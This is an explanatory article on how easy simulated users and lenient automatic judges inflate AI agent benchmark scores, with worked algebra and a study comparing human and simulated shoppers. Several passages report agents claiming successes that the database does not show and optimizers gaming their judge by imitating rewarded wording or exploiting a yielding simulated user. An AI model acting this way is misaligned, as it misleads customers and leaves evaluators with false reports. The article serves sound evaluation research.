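# How Lenient Simulated Users and Lenient Automatic Judges Jointly Inflate AI Agent Scores

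## How a simulated user and an automatic judge produce an agent's score

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task by talking to a person and calling software tools, such as functions that look up or change records in a shop's order database. Companies use agents to handle flight changes, returns and phone faults. To measure how often an agent succeeds, its developers need test conversations in which someone or something plays the customer. In many current tests, a second language model, called the *simulated user*, plays this part. An *automatic judge*, which may be another language model or an ordinary program, then decides whether the agent did the job. The *reported score* is the share of conversations that the judge accepts as successful. But developers really want to know the *human baseline*, which is how often the same agent succeeds at the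 same tasks with real users.

### One task from start to finish

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing agents. Its tasks are set in an online shop and an airline. In an invented task of the same form, a customer named Nora Lind has moved house. The shop's database holds two of her orders that have not shipped, a bookshelf for 120 dollars and a kettle for 45, both with her old address.

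The simulated user starts from an instruction that the agent never sees. It reads roughly, "You are Nora Lind, zip code 60614. You have moved and want everything that has not shipped to go to 18 Alder Street, flat 4. You want to know the total cost of those orders. You do not remember the order numbers. You are in a hurry."

The agent starts with a set of tools and a policy. The example here is the retail policy printed in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench. Under this policy, the agent must identify the customer by email address or by name and zip code. It must also list the details of any change to the database and get an explicit yes before making it.

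The simulated user writes that it has moved and needs its orders sent to a new address. The agent asks for a name and zip code, calls one tool to find the customer and another to fetch the orders, then repeats the new address and asks for confirmation. Once the user confirms, the agent calls the address-changing tool twice, once for the bookshelf and once for the kettle. It reports both changes and a total of 165 dollars. The simulated user thanks the agent and sends a stop marker, which ends the conversation.

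The simulated user sees only the agent's messages, not the tool calls and results that pass between the agent and the database. So when it concludes that it has what it came for, it is relying on what the agent told it. The *transcript*, the record of the conversation, may or may not include the tool calls, which matters a good deal when the transcript is judged.

In τ-bench a fixed program gives the verdict. It compares the final database with the one outcome that the task's writer marked as correct, and it searches the agent's messages for the information the customer needed, here the characters "165". Each check yields 0 or 1, and the reward is their product:

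$$r = r_{\text{database}} \times r_{\text{information}}$$

If the kettle still has the old address, the reward is 0. It is also 0 if both addresses are right but the agent never states the total, or if the agent cancels some third order along the way. There is no partial credit. The reported score is the average of these rewards over all tasks. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026, *Lost in Simulation*), so a single retail verdict changes the retail score by a little under one percentage point. Because language models vary from run to run, testers often repeat each task. τ-bench's reliability measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k independent attempts at the same task; with k = 1 it is the plain average.

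The simulated user's instructions are detailed because an agent's result can be compared with a single correct outcome only if the instructions settle every choice in advance. In an airline example from Barres and colleagues, the traveller wants one particular flight, will pay up to 500 dollars, drops a companion from the booking if and only if the price is higher, and pays with one certificate and nothing else. Few real customers have preferences this complete. The simulated user can answer nearly anything the agent might ask, and only its prompt keeps it from giving all the answers at once. In τ²-bench, the simulated user is prompted to write one message at a time, release information as the agent asks for it, and never invent facts that the scenario lacks.

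### Why simulated users replaced people

The practice of simulating users is older than language models. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) describes simulators that researchers trained on recorded dialogues. A telephone system could then learn by trial and error against a statistical model of its callers, because tests on real callers needed many subjects and made development slow and expensive. τ-bench replaced the statistical model with a general-purpose language model and a written instruction, and τ²-bench then gave the simulated user tools of its own.

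Doubts about the practice are nearly as old as the practice itself. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues wrote that researchers rarely tested the learned strategies on real users.

In τ²-bench's telecom domain, the simulated customer has a mock phone with 30 functions, half of which read its state and half of which change it. In one task, the phone shows no service because airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose. The agent cannot operate the phone, so it has to talk the customer through both repairs. A program then checks that the phone has a connection. Barres and colleagues argue that this design makes the simulated user more dependable because the phone's state determines what the user can report.

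The most obvious reason to replace people with models is price. With GPT-4.1 in both roles, Barres and colleagues paid about 9 cents per task for the agent and 6 cents for the simulated user, and about 40 dollars to run every task in three domains once. In *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, Luo and Gao (2026) of Meta describe human role-play as slow, expensive and inconsistent from one person to the next. They also explain that a company can't replay its old customer chats, because the test needs a user who can react to the new agent. A recorded "yes" or "that one" answered the old agent's question, and it makes no sense if the new agent asks something else or asks in a different order.

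Simulated users also make evaluations easier to repeat. A developer who changes one line of an agent's prompt wants to test it on the same customers the same afternoon. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) note in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* that recruiting real users for every evaluation makes comparisons costly and difficult to repeat. These reasons for using simulated customers don't show whether they act like real ones.

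### Who decides that the agent succeeded

The program in τ-bench is a *rule-based checker*, and the label it computes is a *verifiable reward* because it depends on the outcome, not on anyone's opinion. Yao and colleagues chose rules because they regarded human judgements of a conversation as subjective and noisy. Sierra, the company behind the series, applied the same principle to the new banking tasks in its 2026 version, *𝜏³-Bench*, where an agent succeeds by making the correct updates to the simulated database, regardless of how convincing it sounds. The release also corrected some older tasks whose human-written expected actions were wrong or ambiguous.

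A rule-based checker also misses anything its rules don't cover. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success. If Nora's agent had changed both addresses without asking her to confirm, it would have broken the shop's policy and still scored 1. The information check is crude too, because a search for "165" won't match "a hundred and sixty-five dollars".

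τ²-bench widens the menu of checks. A task may call for the database comparison and the information search, for tests of the final state (the phone has a connection), for particular tool calls, or for statements in ordinary language about the conversation, such as that the agent diagnosed the cause of the fault. A language model has to score that last kind. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, point out that the airline tasks in τ²-bench use deterministic checks throughout, while the retail tasks add a model-scored statement to the database check. "Rule-based" is therefore a matter of degree, and it pays to ask which domain a score comes from.

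Many companies have no annotated correct outcome for their own conversations, so they use a *model judge*, a language model with a rubric. The errors it can detect depend heavily on the information it is given. One of the two judges that Bodhwani and colleagues built at Amazon reads the full transcript, including the tool calls and the customer's goal. In the role of an operations supervisor, it scores the agent from 1 to 7, putting adherence to policy ahead of resolution of the task. If Nora's agent had redirected only the bookshelf, the transcript would show two unshipped orders in the lookup but only one address change, though this judge could still overlook the mismatch.

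The other judge receives only the dialogue, without the tool calls or the task. Its prompt tells it to play an ordinary shopper and rate how the conversation felt. If the agent writes "your deliveries will now go to Alder Street," this judge has no way to check whether the agent changed two orders or one.

Some evaluations also ask the simulated user to rate the conversation it has just had. Its instruction includes the goal, but it has no access to the database, and it wrote half of the transcript it is rating. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues warn that a simulated user can sound natural while approving broken work. When that user is also the judge, its approval counts directly toward the score.

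### The behavioural gap and the evaluative gap

A simulated test can therefore depart from reality in two places. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) named these two gaps and measured them together on τ-bench in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. The *behavioural gap* is the difference between how simulated and real users act, together with the resulting change in the agent's true success. The *evaluative gap* is the difference between the automatic judge's verdicts and the standard taken as true, on the same conversations.

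Suppose Nora's agent changes only the orders a customer mentions and never looks for others. The simulated user, which can see its whole instruction, asks for every unshipped order to go to 18 Alder Street, flat 4, and asks for the total. The agent fetches both orders, changes both and states the total. The checker correctly records a success.

The real Nora types that she has moved and needs the bookshelf sent to her new place. She means to mention the kettle next, but the agent changes only the bookshelf order and tells her that her deliveries will go to Alder Street. She assumes this covers everything and closes the chat, and the kettle goes to her old flat. A perfect judge would have caught this failure if it had occurred in the simulation, but it never did, so this example shows the behavioural gap on its own.

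The evaluative gap can appear even when the simulated user behaves exactly as Nora did. The agent makes the same mistake in the test as it does with her, but a judge that sees only the dialogue finds a brief request, a confident answer and a contented customer, so it records a success.

An easy-going simulated user can also lower an agent's score. Yao and colleagues describe one that approved a recommended lamp without checking it. A more careful user might have objected, and the agent might then have completed the task correctly. Without that objection, the agent can lose a point under a strict database check.

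The evaluative gap also depends on which standard of success one treats as correct. Zhou, Sun and colleagues observe that a predefined outcome can differ from people's judgment of success, for instance when a customer and an agent settle on an acceptable solution that the task's writer did not foresee. If Nora decides mid-conversation to cancel the kettle instead, the database no longer matches the answer key, but she may be perfectly happy. A judge that agrees with her is wrong only if the answer key is the standard.

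### Accept rates and release gates

Two numbers describe how a judge errs. Write *a* for the *true-accept rate*, the share of truly successful conversations that the judge accepts, and *f* for the *false-accept rate*, the share of truly failed conversations that it accepts. A perfect judge has a = 1 and f = 0. If the agent truly succeeds in a share *s* of the simulated conversations, the expected reported score is

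$$\text{reported score} = a\,s + f\,(1 - s) = f + (a - f)\,s$$

Luo and Gao use this identity with terms from medical testing, where *a* is the true-positive rate and *f* is the false-positive rate. Suppose an agent truly succeeds in 60 of 100 simulated conversations, and the judge has *a* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.30. The judge accepts 57 of the 60 successes and 12 of the 40 failures, so the reported score is 69 per cent.

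The difference a − f, which Luo and Gao call the net detection rate, is the share of a real improvement that shows up in the score. It is 0.65 here, so if the agent improved by 10 points, its score would rise by only 6.5. A lenient judge inflates a weak agent's score and also hides part of any progress. This calculation assumes that both rates stay constant, so Luo and Gao advise measuring them again after any change to the product, the mix of customers, the labelling guidelines or the judge.

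The false-accept rate, *f*, is the share of failed conversations that the judge accepted, here 12 out of 40. It is easy to confuse with the share of accepted conversations that had failed, here 12 out of 69, or about 17 per cent. Bodhwani and colleagues use the name "false-accept rate" for this second kind of fraction, which, unlike *f*, depends on how often the agent fails. Where the raters were judging satisfaction, a clearer name for it is the *satisfied-but-failed rate*, the share of conversations rated satisfactory in which the task failed.

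These errors matter when a team uses the score to make a decision. A *release gate* is an automated test whose score determines which version of an agent goes live. In the gate that Bodhwani and colleagues describe, simulated users with assigned personalities converse with each candidate version, a model judge scores the transcripts, and the team promotes the version with the higher score. The gate runs as part of continuous integration, the automatic checks that software teams apply to every change. It costs a few cents per transcript and needs no labelled data from real customers. When a gate only compares two versions, some inflation is tolerable, provided that it raises both scores by about the same amount. But inflation can also lift an agent above a fixed minimum score that it should have missed. If the minimum is 65 per cent, the agent that actually completed 60 of its 100 simulated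 tasks goes live because its reported score is 69.

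## When two lenient errors add, multiply or partly cancel

If an easy simulated user alone adds 12 points to an agent's score and a lenient judge alone adds 9, the two together usually add less than 21. This is because the judge adds points by accepting failures as successes, and an easy user prevents some of those failures. The total exceeds 21 only if the judge is also more lenient towards simulated conversations than towards real ones.

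### Splitting the inflation into three parts

Write $p_h$ for the agent's true success rate with real users, the human baseline, and $p_s$ for its true success rate with simulated users. The judge scores only the simulated conversations, so the accept-rate identity that Luo and Gao use becomes

$$\text{reported score} = a\,p_s + f\,(1 - p_s)$$

The identity is standard, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, rely on it too. The three-part split that follows is this reference's own derivation. Subtracting the human baseline from both sides gives

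$$\text{inflation} = \underbrace{(p_s - p_h)}_{\text{behavioural gap}} + \underbrace{\big[a\,p_h + f(1-p_h) - p_h\big]}_{\text{judge's error with real users}} + \text{joint term}$$

The behavioural gap counts here only through its effect on true success, and the joint term is whatever remains. If *a* and *f* are the same for real and simulated conversations, it works out to

$$\text{joint term} = -(1 - a + f)\,(p_s - p_h)$$

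The factor 1 − a + f is the sum of the judge's two error rates, the share of successes it rejects (1 − a) and the share of failures it accepts (f). It is positive for any imperfect judge, so the joint term is negative whenever the simulated user is easier than real people.

Suppose an agent succeeds with 60 of 100 real users and 72 of 100 simulated ones, and a judge accepts 95 per cent of successes (*a* = 0.95) and 30 per cent of failures (*f* = 0.30). In the simulation, the judge accepts on average 68.4 of the 72 successes and 8.4 of the 28 failures, so the reported score is 76.8 per cent, which is 16.8 points too high. The simulated users alone add 12 points, which is the behavioural gap. The judge alone would add 9 points, because it would report 69 per cent with real users. These two errors sum to 21 points, 4.2 more than the actual error, so the joint term is −4.2.

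Most of the −4.2 arises because the judge has fewer failures to wrongly accept. With real users the agent fails 40 times and the judge accepts 12 of those failures. With simulated users it fails 28 times and the judge accepts 8.4, which is 3.6 fewer. The other 0.6 arises because the judge wrongly rejects 5 per cent of successes, and there are 72 successes with simulated users compared with 60 with real users.

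A 12-point gap is a plausible assumption. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), the mean reward of one unchanged GPT-5.5 agent ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on which model played the user, although this range compares simulated users with each other, not with real people. In *ARGUS* (2026), 48.1 to 60.6 per cent of the successes with ordinary simulators came from conversations in which the simulated user broke its own rules, for instance by disclosing key facts early or giving way when the agent struggled. This share is a poor estimate of the behavioural gap, since many of those conversations would have succeeded anyway. Early disclosure was the most common fault in *UserProxyBench*, and the agent's pass rate was on average 4 points lower where it occurred, though the direction of the difference varied across simulators and domains.

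For a strong agent, an easy simulated user can turn the judge's overstatement into an understatement. Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge overstates success only when the true success rate is below f/(1 − a + f), which is 0.857 for the judge in the example. Above that point, the judge rejects more successes than it accepts failures. If an agent succeeds with 80 per cent of real users and 92 per cent of simulated ones, this judge overstates its success rate by 2 percentage points with real users and understates it by 2.2 points with simulated ones.

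The split also depends on which conversations a team uses to measure its judge's error. In the main example, the error is 4.8 points on simulated conversations, and adding the behavioural gap of 12 gives the full 16.8 with no joint term. On chats with real customers the error is 9 points, so a team that adds the behavioural gap to that figure will overestimate the inflation. A perfect judge would lower the score by 4.8 points, and real users would lower it by 7.8 with the old judge still in place. Each repair lowers the score by less than it would if the other error were already fixed.

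Even when the combined inflation is less than the sum of the two separate errors, it can let an agent wrongly pass a release threshold. If the minimum score is 75 per cent, this agent would fail with only the lenient judge (69) or only the easy user (72), but it passes with both.

### Why the same errors multiply when one counts failures

Suppose the judge never rejects a success, so *a* = 1, and *f* is still 0.30. The agent fails with 40 of 100 real users. The easy user leaves 28 failures, which is 0.7 of the true number, and the judge reports 0.7 of those, or 19.6. The reported failures are therefore

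$$0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$$

of the true failures. In percentage points the joint term is still negative (12 + 12 − 3.6 = 20.4). Both descriptions fit the same conversations, and the choice between them depends on the question. A company that plans its support staff around 1,960 failed conversations in 10,000, and gets 4,000, has been hurt by the multiplication.

Comparing failure rates matters most for good agents, where inflation in points looks trivial. If an agent fails with 5 per cent of real users and both errors have the same proportional effect as before, the reported failure rate is about 2.5 per cent. The score is only about 2.5 points too high, but the company will see about twice as many failures as it expects.

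The product is exact only when *a* = 1. With *a* = 0.95, the judge wrongly counts some successes as failures, and the number of reported failures in the main example is 0.58 times the true number.

### When the errors reinforce each other

So far the judge has had the same accept rates for real and simulated conversations. Let $a_s$ and $f_s$ be its rates on simulated conversations, and keep *a* and *f* for those with real users. The joint term becomes

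$$-(1-a+f)(p_s-p_h) + (a_s-a)\,p_s + (f_s-f)(1-p_s)$$

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) derives the same algebra for comparing the old and new versions of an agent. Li calls the first piece attenuation and the rest the differential component, following older work on misclassification in medical statistics. Attenuation shrinks a difference, while a differential error can change it in either direction.

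The main example has 28 simulated failures, so each percentage point added to $f_s$ adds 0.28 points to the score. The joint term reaches zero at $f_s$ = 0.45. At $f_s$ = 0.50, the judge accepts 14 of the 28 failures and the reported score is 82.4 per cent. The two errors together then inflate the score by 22.4 points, which exceeds the sum of their separate effects by the joint term of 1.4 points.

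A very easy simulated user leaves little room for the two errors to reinforce each other. If the agent succeeds with 90 of 100 simulated users, the joint term stays negative even for a judge that accepts every simulated failure. Reinforcement is strongest where the simulated user barely changes the outcome but changes how failures look to the judge. If true success is 60 per cent with both real and simulated users, but $f_s$ is 0.50 instead of 0.30, the simulation adds 8 points through the judge. Equal success rates do not rule out this effect. On the telecom tasks in *UserProxyBench*, the same agent earned a reward of 0.947 with each of two models playing the user, although those models scored 0.474 and 0.737 for faithful user behaviour.

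A false-accept rate can also rise without any change in how the judge treats a given failure. Suppose that 20 of the 40 failures with real users are obvious and 20 are subtle. The judge accepts 10 per cent of the obvious ones and half of the subtle ones, so *f* = 0.30. If the easy user prevents 12 of the obvious failures, the judge accepts 10.8 of the remaining 28, and the rate rises to 0.39. The joint term is still negative, at −1.8. One of Li's propositions implies that a changed mix of tasks cannot make the joint term positive as long as the simulated user only turns failures into successes. The term can be positive only if the judge responds to something in the simulated conversation besides the task and the outcome, or if the simulated user causes some failures itself.

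There is good evidence that judges' accept rates differ between *agents*. For one judge on biology questions, Fiedler estimated *a* − *f* at 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for another's, although the estimates on mathematics questions were close, at 0.64 and 0.67. Li ran four judges on τ-bench conversations by two agents, and all four judges' verdicts depended on the agent, even after accounting for the task and the outcome. Neither study compares simulated users with real ones. The mechanisms below could raise *f* on simulated conversations, but they are hypotheses to be tested in the later cases.

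The most direct way a lenient simulated user makes errors harder for the judge to detect is by not complaining. A real customer who sees the wrong address in a confirmation is likely to object, which gives the judge a sign that something went wrong. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that simulated users tend to move on quietly after an agent's error instead of pushing back. The transcript then contains less evidence of the same failure.

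Polite closings might have a similar effect. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied τ²-bench conversations in which the agent claimed a success that the database did not show. Three judges rated conversations with confident claims of completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than conversations in which the agent admitted failure, whatever the true outcome. A simulated customer's "perfect, thank you so much" may influence a judge in the same way, but Advani's result covers only the agent's phrases, so this needs a separate test. Advani also found that false claims made up 45 to 48 per cent of failures on airline and retail tasks but only 3 per cent on telecom tasks, where the simulated user can check its own phone. This is consistent with the idea that a user who can contradict the agent makes false claims less likely, but Advani treats it as a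 hypothesis because only one domain has such a user.

When a judge reads only the dialogue, much of its evidence is the user's words, so the user's manner should affect the verdict more than it would if the judge could also see the tool calls. Bodhwani and colleagues' dialogue-only rater provided almost no information about task success, while their judge with access to the tool calls and the task provided some. But better access may not be enough. Advani gave judges the complete task specification, and they still separated false successes from true ones only a little better than chance.

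The last possible cause is the use of one model family in several roles. A judge may favour text that resembles its own, and Bodhwani and colleagues measured such a preference for agents from the judge's family. We don't know whether it extends to the simulated user's half of the transcript. When they replaced their simulated user with a model from another provider, conversations in which the user was satisfied but the agent had failed remained common, which is some evidence against a shared model family as the main cause.

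One could test any of these by running the same agent on the same tasks with real and simulated users, establishing which conversations truly failed, and comparing the judge's accept rates on the failures. If 100 conversations with each kind of user produced 40 failures with real users and 28 with simulated ones, the difference between accept rates of 0.30 and 0.45 would have a standard error of about 12 points, which is too large to establish the sign of the joint term.

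### Strict judges and scores that look right

The two errors can partly cancel when the simulated user is lenient but the judge is strict. Suppose the agent succeeds, as before, in 60 per cent of conversations with real users and 72 per cent with simulated ones, and the judge accepts 80 per cent of successes and 10 per cent of failures. The reported score is then 60.4 per cent, almost the same as the success rate with real users. Yet the judge misclassifies about 17 of every 100 simulated conversations, and 12 of the successes would not have happened with real users.

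A demanding simulated user with a lenient judge gives a similar result. The joint term is positive because a demanding user leaves more failures for the judge to accept. Simulated users do sometimes make tasks harder. In the uncommon cases where the simulated user in *UserProxyBench* strayed from its assigned goal, the agent's pass rate was about 52 points lower.

The table compares these cases for an agent with a human baseline of 60 per cent. All values except the accept rates are in per cent or percentage points.

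| Case | True success in simulation | Accept rates in simulation (a, f) | Reported score | Behavioural gap | Judge's error with real users | Joint term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy user, lenient judge | 72 | 0.95, 0.30 | 76.8 | +12 | +9 | −4.2 |
| Easy user, judge more lenient in simulation | 72 | 0.95, 0.50 | 82.4 | +12 | +9 | +1.4 |
| Easy user, strict judge | 72 | 0.80, 0.10 | 60.4 | +12 | −8 | −3.6 |
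| Demanding user, lenient judge | 50 | 0.95, 0.30 | 62.5 | −10 | +9 | +3.5 |

This kind of cancellation is fragile. If the team with the strict judge replaces its simulated users with realistic ones, the score drops from 60.4 to 52, and the improvement looks like a mistake. The errors also fail to cancel for other agents. An agent that succeeds with 80 per cent of real users and 84 per cent of simulated ones would score 68.8 under the same judge, 11 points too low. So a match between one agent's reported score and its human baseline is weak evidence that the simulator and the judge are sound.

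A strict judge can also lower one agent's score more than another's. In Li's τ-bench comparison, one judge reversed a nine-point difference in reward between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that did not affect the reward. Whether the judge or the reward was wrong is debatable. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues in which 27 to 78 per cent of the successes reported on τ-bench involved procedural violations. If success includes following the shop's policy, some of the judge's apparent strictness is due to the reward being too lenient.

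### Choosing the best of many inflated scores

Teams usually try several prompts or models and keep the one with the highest score. This inflates the reported score further, even if the simulator and the judge are perfect. Suppose several candidates are equally good and each has an expected reported score of 76.8 per cent. On a test of 115 tasks, chance moves each score by about 3.9 points (one standard deviation). According to the standard multipliers in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), the best of 4 independent draws lies on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 16 lies 1.77 above. The winner of 4 would then score about 81 on average, and the winner of 16 about 84. The real effect is smaller when candidates are tested on the same tasks, because their chance errors are partly shared.

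In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect on public leaderboards by repeatedly resampling the tasks and re-ranking the models. Their correction lowered the leading τ²-bench score from 69.0 to 65.9 on the 50 airline tasks and from 84.2 to 82.0 on the 114 retail tasks. In each domain, they could not clearly separate five of the seven models from one another. The correction covers only luck in the choice of tasks, so any error from the simulated user or the judge remains in the adjusted scores.

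The effect grows when a team reuses a small test many times. Hu and Tang let models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds and keep each version that scored better. The final score exceeded accuracy on unseen items by 13 to 20 points with 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Their tasks were question classification and school mathematics, with no simulated user or model judge, so these figures show the effect of selection alone.

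New test items remove this kind of luck on average, but they do not remove a bias that the simulator and judge would repeat on any item. Candidates differ in how much they benefit from an easy user or a lenient judge, and selection favours those that benefit most. Suppose true success varies across candidates with a standard deviation of 3 points, and inflation varies independently with a standard deviation of 4. Scores then have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the best of 16 candidates scores about 8.8 points above average. About 3.2 of those points come from higher true success and about 5.7 from extra inflation, which adding more tasks would not remove.

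An automatic optimizer can find such weaknesses without anyone looking for them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes one that raised its score by imitating the wording its judge rewarded, because this was easier than becoming more precise. *ARGUS* likewise warns that an agent trained on task success alone may learn to exploit a simulated user that gives in too easily.

Selection by a weak judge may also bring little real improvement. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), a judge had to choose the best of four chat replies to each of 5,000 prompts. Across all replies, its scores correlated moderately with the reference scores (0.47), but its choices captured only 21 per cent of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones. Much of the correlation came from agreement about which prompts had good replies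 in general, which does not help in choosing between replies to the same prompt. A similar problem arises at a release gate when the candidates are close in quality, because small differences in inflation can then decide which one wins.

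## Lost in Simulation: people in four countries compared with simulated shoppers

The 12-point behavioural gap in the earlier examples was an assumption. Seshadri and colleagues measured a real one by having people play the user in τ-bench retail tasks. GPT-4o was the agent in every conversation, and the same rule-based checker scored them all, whether the user was a person or simulated. If success means a reward of 1 from that checker, then *a* = 1 and *f* = 0, so the judge adds no error and the joint term is zero. Any difference between the success rates with people and with simulated users is then the behavioural gap. Zhou and colleagues also hold the agent and the checker fixed in a larger τ-bench study with people.

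The checker's flaws could still affect the comparison, because people may be more likely than a simulated user that sticks to its instruction to settle for an alternative that fails the database check.

### Eighteen tasks at six levels of difficulty

τ-bench does not rate its tasks for difficulty, so Seshadri and colleagues ran the retail set five times with GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated user. A task that succeeded in three of the five runs has a simulated success rate of 60 per cent. They then chose three tasks at each of the six possible rates, from 0 to 100 per cent.

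In one of the hardest tasks, a customer wants to swap a 500 ml water bottle for the 1000 ml bottle from another recent order, in a different material if necessary. In a task at the 60 per cent level, a customer wants to exchange a skateboard for a shorter bamboo one, choosing the most expensive after hearing all the options and prices. The customer also wants to exchange a garden hose for the type in a pending order.

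The participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Most groups had about 40 people. Each person did four of the 18 tasks in a chat window, two from the three harder levels and two from the three easier ones. The researchers removed names and personality cues from the instructions for both people and simulated users. They told participants to chat as they normally would, but not to invent details.

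### The calibration error

To compare the two kinds of user, Seshadri and colleagues adapted the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which normally tests whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Their version is the average distance between success with people and success with simulated users:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i w_i\,\lvert h_i - s_i\rvert$$

Here $h_i$ is the success rate with people at difficulty level *i*, $s_i$ is the rate with simulated users, and $w_i$ is the share of human conversations at that level.

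Suppose there are three levels, at which the agent succeeds with 0, 60 and 100 per cent of simulated users and with 20, 50 and 90 per cent of people. A quarter of the human conversations are at each of the first two levels and half are at the last. Then

$$\text{ECE} = 0.25 \times 20 + 0.25 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 10 = 12.5 \text{ points}$$

The weighted average success rates, 65 and 62.5 per cent, are only 2.5 points apart because the simulation underestimates success at one level and overestimates it at the other two. A high ECE therefore means that the simulation estimates success at individual levels poorly, but it is not evidence that the overall score is inflated.

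### Too low on the hardest tasks, too high on moderate ones

With US participants, the agent succeeded in 45.2 per cent of conversations, averaged over the six levels, and the ECE was 15.1 points. The corresponding simulated success rate is 50 per cent, the average of the six levels (0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100). Any selection with equal numbers of tasks at each level would give this rate, however good the agent was.

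The paper also gives a success rate of 67.8 per cent with GPT-4o as the simulated user, but this covers all 115 retail tasks, which are easier on average than the balanced 18. Most of the 22.6-point difference between this rate and the 45.2 per cent on the 18 tasks comes from the choice of tasks, since the difference is 4.8 points when both rates are measured on the same 18.

This small average combines large errors in opposite directions. The simulation underestimated the agent by 31 points on the three hardest tasks, where the agent never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded in 30.8 per cent of conversations with people. It overestimated the agent by 21 points on three moderate tasks, where the agent succeeded 60 per cent of the time with simulated users but in only 39.0 per cent of conversations with people.

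If all six levels have about equal weight, the averages imply that success at the other four levels was about 50 per cent with people and 60 per cent in simulation. The ECE means that success with people could have exceeded simulated success at any of these four levels only slightly, if at all. The simulation therefore underestimated success only on the hardest tasks, so the direction of a benchmark's overall bias depends on how many such tasks it contains.

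The agent's score also depends on which model simulates the user. Across all 115 tasks, the same GPT-4o agent scored 67.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user, 71.3 with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Seshadri and colleagues could not tell whether the score was nearly 9 points higher with the newer Sonnet because that model is more capable or because its training data included the benchmark. In either case, the behavioural gap depends on the simulator, and the 4.8 points apply only when GPT-4o simulates the user.

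### How much could be regression to the mean

A task that fails in five runs out of five is probably difficult, but bad luck probably contributed too. If the same simulated user tried such tasks again, the success rate would on average be a little higher, and for tasks with five successes it would be a little lower. This *regression to the mean* would make people look more successful than simulated users on the hardest tasks even if both behaved identically.

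The size of the effect depends on how much the tasks truly differ. The results published with Sierra's *tau-bench* code give GPT-4o a retail pass^1 of 0.604 and a pass^2 of 0.491. If every task had the same chance of success, pass^2 would be 0.604² = 0.365, so some tasks must be much easier than others. A beta distribution, a standard curve for probabilities that vary from case to case, fits both numbers when its parameters are 0.54 and 0.35. It also predicts a pass^3 of 0.431, and the published value is 0.430. Under this curve, a task with *k* successes in five runs has an expected success rate in new runs of

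$$\frac{k + 0.54}{5.89}$$

This gives 9 per cent for tasks that never succeeded and 60 per cent for tasks that succeeded three times. Regression to the mean would therefore explain about 9 of the 31 points at the hardest level and none of the 21 points at the 60 per cent level.

But each level has only three tasks, so luck with individual tasks also matters. At the 60 per cent level, the true simulated success rate of the three tasks could easily be 11 points higher or lower than expected (one standard deviation). After adding sampling error among the participants, the 21-point overestimate is a little less than two standard errors, and it is one of the two largest of the six differences. The 22 points remaining at the hardest level are about three standard errors, so the evidence is stronger for the underestimate on the hardest tasks than for the overestimate on moderate ones.

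Based on the curve, the simulated average across all 18 tasks would be about 52 per cent in new runs. The behavioural gap with US participants would then be about 6 points instead of 4.8, with a standard error of about 4.

Noise affects the ECE more because chance differences in either direction count as error. Even if people and simulated users had identical true success rates on every task, five runs of 18 tasks would produce an ECE of about 9 points on average. The observed 15.1 should therefore be compared with 9 rather than 0.

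These estimates all assume that task difficulty varied about as much for Seshadri and colleagues as in Sierra's runs. Raising the curve's mean from 60.4 to 67.8 per cent changes the estimates for single levels by only about a point. The curve fits less well for tasks that look easy. It predicts a retail pass^8 of 31 per cent for GPT-4o, but Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) found one below 25 per cent, so tasks with five successes are probably less reliable than the curve implies.

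Another experiment by Seshadri and colleagues shows how unstable the levels are. They told the simulated user to use polite phrases no more than once or twice per conversation and reran the 18 tasks. Eleven tasks changed level, and average success fell from 50.0 to 46.7 per cent. They concluded that estimates of difficulty are sensitive to the prompt. But according to the fitted curve, about 10 of the 18 tasks would change level in a rerun with exactly the same prompt, so the experiment cannot distinguish an effect of politeness from chance. Rerunning the tasks with the original prompt would provide the missing comparison.

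The part of the pattern that is not noise may arise because people and simulated users find different tasks difficult. Tasks chosen because simulated users do badly on them would then look easier with people, even if simulated users have no special weakness on hard tasks.

### Differences between groups of users

The comparison between groups of people is more reliable, because every group did the same 18 tasks with the same agent and the success rates do not depend on the simulated runs. The agent succeeded with 50.6 per cent of speakers of Standard American English but only 39.4 per cent of speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak.

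| Age of US participants | Success, Standard American English (per cent) | Success, AAVE (per cent) | ECE, Standard American English (points) | ECE, AAVE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2 | 41.0 | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2 | 39.9 | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1 | 33.4 | 14.5 | 20.5 |
| All ages | 50.6 | 39.4 | 11.7 | 20.3 |

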